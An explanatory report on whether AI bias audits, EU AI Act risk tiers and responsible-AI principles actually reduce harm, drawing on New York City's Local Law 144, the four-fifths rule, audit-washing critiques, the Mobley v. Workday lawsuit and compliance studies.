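# How effective are AI audits, risk classifications and responsible-AI principles at preventing harm?

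## What audits, risk tiers and principles are, and how they are meant to prevent harm

Governments and companies use AI audits, legal risk tiers and responsible-AI principles to try to keep artificial intelligence from harming people. An audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone to account. A risk tier is a legal category that sets what the makers and users of a system must do, based on how dangerous lawmakers presume that kind of system to be. Responsible-AI principles are published statements of the values or limits an organisation says it will observe. In practice the three overlap. For example, the European Union requires a formal check of systems in its high-risk tier before sale, and a company may invite auditors in to show that it keeps its principles.

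### An example of each

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups, usually by race and sex. Suppose a retailer uses software to decide which job applicants get an interview. An auditor calculates the share of men and the share of women the software moved forward, does the same for racial groups, and compares the rates. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain tools like this to have an audit every year and publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*), so a retailer whose audit shows large gaps between groups can publish the summary and keep using the software under this law.

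The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems into four tiers. It bans those in the top tier, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work for purposes other than medicine or security. High-risk systems, which include those that help judges interpret the law, may go on the market only if the provider (the organisation that makes the system) has reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Limited-risk systems carry lighter duties, mostly about openness, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else counts as minimal risk, and the Act only encourages its makers to adopt voluntary codes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three tiers, because some legal scholars deny that limited risk is a separate level. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with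 its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating it, so a tier is closer to a presumption about a kind of use than to a measurement of a particular product.

Principles are the loosest of the three. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for client firms and committed itself to fairness. Because that commitment gave little guidance on how to write software, the company had to decide what fairness meant in practice. It kept attributes such as race out of its models' training data, and before delivering a model to a client, it tested whether the model passed groups of candidates at similar enough rates. Other organisations' lists add principles such as safety, transparency and privacy, and these can conflict. For example, disclosing how a system works helps outsiders hold its maker to account, but it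 may also expose personal data or trade secrets. A voluntary commitment is narrower than a principle. It is a specific public promise that an outsider could in theory check, but that no law compels the company to keep.

### Harm, and why compliance is something else

Harm here means damage to people, such as when an applicant misses out on a job because a faulty filter rejected her, a family loses benefits, a car injures a pedestrian, someone uses an image generator to make abusive pictures of a classmate, or the police accuse the wrong man. The AI Act describes it as harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fundamental rights include dignity, data protection, equal treatment and a fair trial.

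The Houston school district, for example, used a proprietary algorithm to estimate each teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores, and used the resulting ratings to decide on pay rises and dismissals. Kun recounts that neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated the ratings. The teachers eventually won in court, and the district stopped using the algorithm about a decade after it had started.

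Compliance means doing what a rule demands, and whether a company files its audit on time doesn't determine whether it hurts anyone. The clearest example of this gap comes from *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of the software American crime laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA is present in a crime-scene sample. Laboratories test the software themselves before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard sets out how. Its drafters meant laboratories to find the conditions under which the software fails and then rule out its use under those conditions. Jin and colleagues read five published test reports. All five could pass as compliant, but none set such limits. The standard's wording allowed this, partly because laboratories need only "address" or "consider" various factors, with no minimum amount of testing.

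Laboratories also cite compliance with the standard when they ask judges to admit the software's results as evidence. A weak check may therefore be worse than none if it leads a court to trust a result it would otherwise have questioned. Critics call it audit-washing when a weak or narrow audit is used to make a system look safe or fair. Jin and colleagues show that an audit can comply with the standard yet fail to serve the standard's purpose, but they studied only five reports and no verdicts, and the number of defendants harmed is unknown.

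### Five steps from a rule to less harm

For any of the three instruments to reduce harm, five things have to happen.

1. **The instrument covers the right systems.** The retailer's hiring software has to fall within the law, and the retailer has to accept that it does.
2. **The check detects the problem.** If the software turns down qualified women, the auditor's figures have to reveal it.
3. **Someone with power learns of it.** This might be a regulator, a court, a big customer or the retailer's own management. A table that nobody reads changes nothing.
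4. **That person or body gets the system changed or stopped.**
5. **Harm falls.** This does not follow automatically from the fourth step. The retailer might drop the software and hand the work back to managers who are just as biased, or the vendor might sell the same product to someone else.

Kun's own account of accountability covers the middle of this sequence. In it, a "forum", such as a regulator or court, asks for an explanation, discusses the answer, passes judgment and imposes a sanction. The developer then updates the system. Kun treats this update as the real aim, since punishing past conduct does little for the people the system will assess in the future.

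Risk tiers and principles go through the same steps differently. A ban goes straight to the fourth step, provided somebody recognises that a product falls under it. For a high-risk system, the provider does most of the detecting, before sale. With principles, the company usually decides for itself what they cover, checks its own work and chooses whether to act. The whole sequence may therefore run inside one organisation, where no outsider can notice that it has stopped.

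All five steps must succeed for the effect to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of success if the steps before it succeed. All five would then succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A perfect test at the second step would raise that only to 24%. Better auditing methods are useful, but they cannot make up for a law that leaves out most systems or a regulator that never acts.

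Audits can also prevent harm through deterrence. A company that expects an audit may repair its system beforehand, so harm falls even though the auditor finds nothing. Kun quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who says that officials who foresee a bad verdict adjust their policies in advance. Deterrence still depends on the steps, because a company has little to fear from a check that would not catch it or a regulator that would not respond. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a long run of clean audits could mean that companies fixed their systems, that the systems were harmless all along, or that the audits were too weak to find the problems.

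### Who audits, and what they examine

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, count an assessment as independent if the people who carry it out are operationally separate from the team that engineered the system. This is a weak requirement that internal auditors can meet, even though they work for the same company as the engineers. *Auditing of AI* (2024) also calls for operational independence, whether the auditor is internal or external.

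Third-party auditors are separate from both the maker and the user of the system, though one of the two often pays them. Usage of the term varies. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor hired by the audited organisation "external" and reserve "third-party" for one it did not hire. Their narrower definition makes financial ties between auditors and organisations easier to see.

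Other auditors test a system without the company's invitation. Researchers borrowed the method from older studies of discrimination, in which two testers who differ only in, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and the researchers compare the answers over many such pairs. With software, they can send in real or simulated users and record the system's outputs. These auditors are independent of the company, but they see little beyond those outputs.

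Auditors invited by a company see more than outsiders do, but the company helps set the terms. In 2020 researchers audited pymetrics with help from its staff, who explained the code and assisted them with it. The researchers agreed to give the company 30 days to deal with any bad findings before publishing them. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments of the companies that build the most advanced AI models rely on public information and public products, and when assessors do see private information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what they publish. The paper recommends giving outside auditors deep and secure access. A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, which is a reason to give auditors a legal right to it.

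Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of a model tests only the trained software, while an audit of a whole system in use also covers the people and equipment around it. This difference is large for the DNA software, because the analyst must first estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and that estimate strongly affects the result. Testing the software with correct inputs would miss the analyst's errors, and Jin and colleagues found that the laboratories mostly measured narrow software performance. An audit of an organisation, which is what *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, examines how a company builds, tests and protects its systems, and whether its safety claims are true. A good result at one level is weak evidence about the others, because a careful company can still release a faulty model, and a hospital or an employer can misuse a model that passed its audit.

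### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Most bias audits of hiring tools mainly calculate two numbers for each group, a selection rate and an impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score applicants without selecting any, New York's auditors instead use the share of each group that scores above the median.

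The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a difference in selection rates that is large enough and statistically reliable enough to prompt scrutiny. The women's impact ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool does not break the rule, but it would have if one fewer woman had advanced.

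A single applicant should not make that much difference, and the guidelines allow for this. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The table applies the rule to four cases. Its last column gives the probability, on a standard two-sided z-test, that a gap at least this wide would arise by chance if the tool treated both groups alike.

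| Applicants who advance | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.80 | No | 16% |
| 50 of 100 men, 39 of 100 women | 0.50 and 0.39 | 0.78 | Yes | 12% |
| 500 of 1,000 men, 400 of 1,000 women | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.80 | No | Under 0.001% |
| 48 of 80 White, 12 of 40 Black applicants | 0.60 and 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.2% |

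The second tool breaks the rule, but most statisticians would call the evidence thin. The third satisfies it, although the gap is almost certainly not due to chance and leaves 100 fewer women than men with a chance at the job. The fourth case is the worked example in the EEOC's guidance on hiring software, *Select Issues* (2023). *Select Issues* called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that meeting it might not be enough to show that a tool is lawful.

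The ratio also leaves out a good deal, however large the sample. It only compares groups with each other, so a tool that rejects good candidates at random, men and women alike, scores a perfect 1. An employer can also raise the women's ratio in the first example from 0.8 to 1 either by advancing ten more women or by advancing ten fewer men, which doesn't help any women.

The rule is also not the legal test of discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, a claim of unintentional discrimination has three stages. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that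 would have caused less disparity. An impact ratio is relevant mainly to the first stage, where courts often prefer tests of statistical significance.

The federal guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, reasoning that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent and so push them to make decisions by race. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency was aiming to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Lawyers and economists who spoke to Bloomberg Government for *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds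 Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) stressed that the Justice Department's opinion does not stop private lawsuits or state enforcement. New York City's rules contain their own definition of the impact ratio, so employers there would still publish their ratios even if the federal benchmark for interpreting them disappeared.

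## Four views of whether they work

Researchers, lawmakers, lawyers and businesses disagree about whether audits, risk tiers and principles prevent harm, and most lean towards one of four views. The first is that the instruments work if people build them well. The second is that they mostly produce paperwork. The third is that harm falls when companies face lawsuits, bans and firm legal duties. The fourth is that the rules cost more than they save. Many people combine these views. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists among the gaps in UK policy both independent checks on companies' safety claims, which the first camp wants, and liability and redress, which the third wants.

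### The instruments work if people build them well

Ajunwa's *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021) opens with two job applicants. A mother applies online for a shop job and enters the hours her children are at school. The form returns an error each time, and she gives up. A 53-year-old man can't select his graduation year because the menu goes back only to 2000. Neither finishes the application, and the software may keep no record that they tried. A selection rate would also omit them, because nobody rejected them.

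Ajunwa, a law professor, argues that audits should be compulsory. She and several other scholars read anti-discrimination law as giving employers a duty of care to avoid practices that restrict equal opportunity. An employer that uses software for part of its hiring still has that duty, and she argues that it must audit the software regularly because it can't otherwise know whether the software excludes people. Audits need data, so the employer must also keep records, including records of failed attempts like those two. Pauline Kim had argued earlier that the law allows employers to audit their algorithms and correct the bias they find. Ajunwa goes further, saying the spirit of the law requires them to do so.

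She thinks the greatest obstacle for rejected applicants is proof, which records and audits would help provide. Her plan combines internal audits, an outside certificate called the Fair Automated Hiring Mark, and union bargaining over what data employers collect and how they use it. The weak point is the duty of care, which is a scholarly reading of the law and not settled doctrine. Without a statute like New York's requiring audits, an employer can decline to audit and wait to be sued.

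*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the fullest statement of this view as it applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote it with 47 co-authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Several of them work for organisations that test models for developers, which would gain from more auditing. The paper first argues that outsiders notice problems insiders miss, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts and a developer may not know enough about, say, biological weapons to judge how its model could be misused. Its main evidence is that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This supports the second and fourth of the five steps, detection and repair, but does not show how much harm the problems would have caused.

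Their second argument is that outside audits help safety teams resist pressure from managers. A developer wants to release its model quickly, but it also decides whether the model is safe enough to release, so its managers may press the safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. An outside auditor does not report to those managers. A safety engineer who expects an audit can also tell her boss that the auditor will find the problem anyway, which gives her a stronger case for delay than her own judgement alone.

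There is also a market argument for audits. Customers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, because both claim to be safe even though only the careful one has spent money on safety. Credible audits would let buyers and insurers identify and reward careful developers. They would also save each hospital or bank from investigating the same model separately. This works best if most developers take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that if only the responsible ones do, they bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the rest.

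The case for risk tiers is similar. Regulators have few inspectors, and most AI products are low-risk, like spam filters, so tiers help inspectors decide where to look first. Brundage and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to the supply chain, where fixing one widely used model improves every product built on it.

Holders of this view admit that many existing audits are poor. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares them with audits of company accounts, where auditors have three reasons to be honest. An accounting firm that misses a fraud loses its reputation, as Ernst & Young did over some $2 billion missing at the German company Wirecard. Professional standards limit how much an auditor can leave out. The law makes auditors liable if they take part in a fraud or enable it through negligence. Brookings found that none of the three applies to auditors of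 hiring software. If an auditor clears a tool and a court later finds that it discriminates, the auditor owes nothing unless its contract says so. Farley and Lansang (2025) also take financial auditing as their model, and call for government-mandated audits by professionals who follow fixed standards under official oversight. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, are harsher about current practice, which they say can be actively harmful, but they too want better audits rather than fewer.

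The phrase "if built well" makes this view hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed audit was badly built. To make the view testable, they have to name in advance the features that make an audit work, such as access to internal data or a regulator that acts on the findings. Others can then check whether audits with those features prevent more harm.

### They mostly produce paper

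The British accounting scholar Michael Power gave the classic account of the second view in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot watch every operation or lesson, so they came to check the organisation's own system of control instead, looking at whether it had targets, procedures and records. An organisation can produce these without doing its work any better. Power described two ways this goes wrong. Staff may keep the audit apart from the real work, preparing files for the auditor while everything else goes on as before. Or they may reshape the work around the audit and start doing whatever leaves a good record. In both cases the audit reassures outsiders, who rarely find out whether the reassurance is justified.

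Power also noticed that when an audited company collapses, people usually blame that particular audit and demand a stricter one. They seldom ask whether auditing can work at all. He would see the same pattern in how supporters of the first view respond to bad AI audits.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how firms can shape the meaning of a law that is supposed to constrain them. Her work, from a 1992 article to the book *Working Law* (2016), examined how employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without saying exactly what an employer must do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, which became standard at respectable companies. Judges then began to treat the presence of these structures as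 evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had thus largely defined what it meant to obey the law. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. She allowed that such structures sometimes bring real change, but said courts were poor at telling when.

AI law creates similar opportunities. The crime laboratories described earlier wrote test reports that satisfied a vague standard, then cited the standard to persuade judges. A new Connecticut law on hiring software does not require bias audits, but lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. On the first view, this sensibly rewards testing. Edelman's theory predicts that companies will buy the cheapest test a judge will accept.

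Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu apply the worry to AI audits in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They compare audit-washing to greenwashing, in which a company takes credit for protecting the environment without doing so. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce, because people who would otherwise object to a system do not object once someone has certified it. They attribute much of the danger to a lack of agreement on who should carry out an audit, what it should cover and which standards it should apply.

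HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. According to Brookings, ORCAA read the company's documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outsiders about possible improvements, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. The auditors were open about these limits, but HireVue misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Brookings still thinks the audit may have helped HireVue improve its methods, so a weak audit may still be useful to the company. But an employer that had seen only the press release would have had a false impression of the audit.

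Published principles face their own version of the objection. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher, set it out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which do influence how doctors behave. Mittelstadt argued that they work in medicine because of four things AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. Software developers answer to employers and shareholders.
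- Medicine has a long professional history, which tells doctors what good practice looks like.
- Hospitals have tested ways to turn a principle into a decision, such as ethics committees and consent procedures.
- A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit.

He thought that without these, agreement on a word such as "fairness" hides disagreement about what to build. His argument does not rule out AI developers acquiring some of the four, for instance through licensing.

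In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaigners, and found that only some led to the consequences the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule. They add that auditors under contract to a company typically try to limit its legal exposure, while those without a contract aim to protect the public but risk retaliation when they publish.

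This second view explains well why outsiders learn so little from a tidy audit file, but it is less good at explaining the audits that did have consequences. Kun, summarising Birhane and colleagues, cites the UK's data protection regulator, which fined TikTok for misusing children's data. A regulator that can demand documents and impose fines has more power than a consultant paid by HireVue. Power and Edelman mostly studied checks that organisations ran or paid for themselves, so their theories apply better to those than to inspections with legal force. Power and Edelman also say little about what should replace audits, and the third view starts with that question.

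### Liability, bans and duties prevent harm

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of the British Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. It concluded that British law on AI is patchy, and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A local council that buys software usually has less money and expertise than the company that made it, and often cannot see how the software works. The committee's central principle is that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent the harm.

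*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a call for Parliament to pass an AI Bill and set up a regulator that can take systems off the market. The Bill would ban AI that uses subliminal techniques or infers people's emotions, as well as inappropriate uses of profiling and biometric data. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them. Everyone in the supply chain would owe duties of care suited to their role, and organisations would have to tell people when AI was involved in a significant decision about them. That last duty matters because someone who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain about it.

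These proposals share much with the first view. The committee wants the law to sort systems by risk, and approving a product in advance would almost certainly require someone to test it. But a system that failed the committee's check could not go on sale, whereas under New York's law an employer can publish a bad audit and keep using the system. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose. That would include the EU, although his committee thought the AI Act could be a useful starting point for the duties of care it proposes. The proposals are untested in Britain, and the committee left the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation.

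### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of liability is an American lawsuit against Workday, whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, many of which use it to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sued Workday itself in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that the laws in question apply to employers.

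In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims against Workday go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so a party that takes over a traditional part of hiring for employers, such as deciding whom to reject, can be liable as their agent. The judge saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. She also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it had no idea. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. On Workday's reading of the law, then, nobody would be liable for that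 discrimination.

The ruling means only that Workday could be liable, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, also points out that if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet software's maker is not the employer's agent. Workday's exposure therefore covers what its own AI does, and an employer remains responsible for criteria it chose itself. Sarah Bana, a business-school researcher who studies hiring algorithms, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the hiring firm, not the vendor, bears the legal exposure. The 2024 ruling suggests that both can be exposed at once.

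In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. Three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the case now includes a claim of sex discrimination. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes that Workday estimates would include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse, and to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This suggests that some plaintiffs are blaming the wrong cause. But it is weak evidence on whether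 the tools discriminate, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence anyway, and a biased tool would change how often that happened and to whom. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

The case also shows how little a lawsuit can reveal. Workday has tested its skills-matching feature for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request for the test data. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice and the company had not given it to a regulator. The plaintiffs also failed to get the applicant records they would need to measure any disparity themselves, because those records belong to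 Workday's customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to run bias tests under legal counsel so that they can also keep the results private.

A company that follows this advice may learn that its tool is biased while the people the tool rejects cannot find out. Supporters of the first view have a good reply to the third. If the law required companies to submit their test results to a regulator, the argument for privilege would be weaker, and audits would provide some of the evidence that lawsuits lack. Liability would in turn give companies a reason to act on bad audit results.

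The third view addresses the complaint about paperwork, at least in principle, because a plaintiff can win by proving a disparity however good the company's files look. But Edelman found that courts, too, accepted symbols of compliance. Lawsuits are also slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about who may join the case. Bans and prior approval avoid this delay by acting before the harm, but officials must then judge a product in advance and may block a useful one.

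### The rules cost more than they save

Business groups have pressed this last point hardest. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. They said that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European firms. The EU has since delayed the duties on high-risk systems. In the United States the Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, backed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The Chamber mainly objected that companies would have to obey a different law in every state.

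Hiring software is one example. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes three sets of rules for it. Two employment lawyers wrote the paper for the foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise.

| Place | In force from | Bias audit | Notice | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Yearly, by an independent auditor, with a published summary | To candidates, including the type of data collected | Fines for each day of a violation |
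| Illinois | January 2026 | None | To employees; the state has postponed its detailed rules | Bans AI with discriminatory effects and the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups |
| Connecticut | October 2027 | None | To applicants and employees, including the tool's trade name and data sources | Courts may consider anti-bias testing |

An employer that recruits in all three places needs an audit for one and different notices for each. Illinois law also covers generative AI built into ordinary office software, so the employer must find out which of its programs count. The lawyers advise companies to list every tool, collect information from vendors and test for unequal effects even where the law doesn't require it. They do not estimate what this costs. Part of the cost is fixed, so it weighs more on a firm hiring ten people a year than on one hiring ten thousand.

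In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, estimated that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. His is one of the few totals with a stated method. He took the finding of a study for the European Commission that compliance could add as much as 17% to the cost of an AI system, and applied that rate to all projected AI spending. Researchers behind the study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies with none of the required practices already in place. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, which would reduce Mueller's total to between €1.5 billion and €4.7 billion. The total would be lower still if some companies already test and document their systems. Neither calculation includes the value of any harm the Act prevents.

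Another argument is that a rule can leave more people facing discrimination if it scares employers away from software that is somewhat biased, but less so than the managers it would replace. Brookings cites a 2017 review of 28 studies that found no fall in hiring discrimination against Black Americans over 25 years. The harm from not adopting fairer software is hard to see, because nobody audits managers' hunches or knows which applicants the software would have helped. Brookings itself favours stronger audits, and warns that nobody had systematically measured how hiring algorithms perform in practice. The argument holds only if the software is fairer than the managers, and finding that out requires some kind of test.

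Whether a rule is worth its cost also depends on whether the five steps described earlier succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs $20,000, that one tool in ten is biased, and that a biased tool does $1 million of damage if nobody stops it. If every step worked, the average audit would prevent $100,000 of damage, five times its cost. If all five steps succeeded only 17% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, it would prevent $17,000, which is less than its cost. The calculation ignores deterrence, which would favour the audit, and false alarms, which would count against it. The second and fourth views often go together because someone who believes that audits produce only paperwork will think almost any cost too high.

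Supporters of audits reply that audits partly pay for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects a shared audit to replace many separate investigations by customers, and Farley and Lansang say that audits need not discourage innovation. Both claims are forecasts. Conflicting state laws are a burden, but they are as much an argument for one national rule as for no rules, and a national rule could be strict. The fourth view offers the least to someone like Mobley, if his allegations are right. Without audits or liability, the people the software wrongly rejects bear all the harm from its mistakes, while the company that gains from it bears none.

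### The questions on which the four views part

Much of this dispute is about facts, and evidence on six questions would move people from one view to another.

1. **Do companies carry out the audits that the law requires, and does anyone enforce it?** The first view needs the answer to be yes, or at least that better enforcement could make it so. If few companies comply, the second view gains, and the total cost is also lower than the fourth view fears.
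2. **Do bias audits detect discrimination?** An audit that misses most of it gives false comfort, as Goodman and Tréhu warn, and adds little to a lawsuit.
3. **Why do systems that pass their checks still cause harm?** If the cause is narrow testing, better audits could fix it. If companies choose narrow tests because they pay for them, Power and Edelman have the better explanation.
4. **Do risk tiers identify the systems that cause harm?** Both the first view and the Joint Committee rely on lawmakers being able to tell in advance which uses are dangerous. The fourth view expects them to burden harmless products, and they may also miss harmful ones.
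5. **Do published principles change what companies do?** Mittelstadt expects little change without professional duties and penalties behind them.
6. **Is there less harm where these instruments are in use?** A clear fall would count heavily against the second view, and would give the fourth a benefit to set against its costs. If harm fell only where companies also faced lawsuits or bans, that would favour the third.

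## Are required bias audits carried out and enforced?

The best evidence on whether required bias audits are carried out and enforced comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, was the first law in the world to make companies obtain bias audits of commercial software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, published two drafts of the detailed rules before adopting a final version in April 2023. It began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

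### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, categorise or make recommendations about job applicants or employees seeking promotion. To be covered, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, it meets this test only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

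Suppose two retailers license the same software for scoring job applicants. One interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because its recruiters give equal weight to the score and their own reading of each CV. Applicants have no way of knowing how recruiters weigh the score.

In the yearly audit, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require figures for age or disability. Auditors may not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the department keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer posts the summary on its own website but does not have to send the city a copy, and there is no central register.

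At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The rules state that employers do not have to offer an alternative process, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" of the software.

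Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation. The law doesn't require any particular audit result, so the penalties apply to missing audits and notices, not to bad results, as DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms.

### Few employers have published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for bias audits on employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained them to search as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

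These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it used no such software, or because it had decided that its software fell outside the definition. It may have been waiting for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and not published the result. It may also have hidden the report so deep in its website that the students missed it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

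The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covers. The 14 audits would mean a rate of 50% if 28 of the 267 employers with New York jobs were using covered tools, but 10% if 140 were. The researchers emailed employers to ask whether the law covered them, and 23 of the 26 that replied said it did not. Another said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. One employer that posted an audit argued in a long accompanying disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

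The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it offers little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants. The study also took place when bias auditing was a new industry. Even so, the published audits were hard to find. Students who had been trained in what to look for clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, in searches that often found nothing.

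The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, all but nine (about 98%) were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have just stopped using the tool. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad audits, but it doesn't prove that they are.

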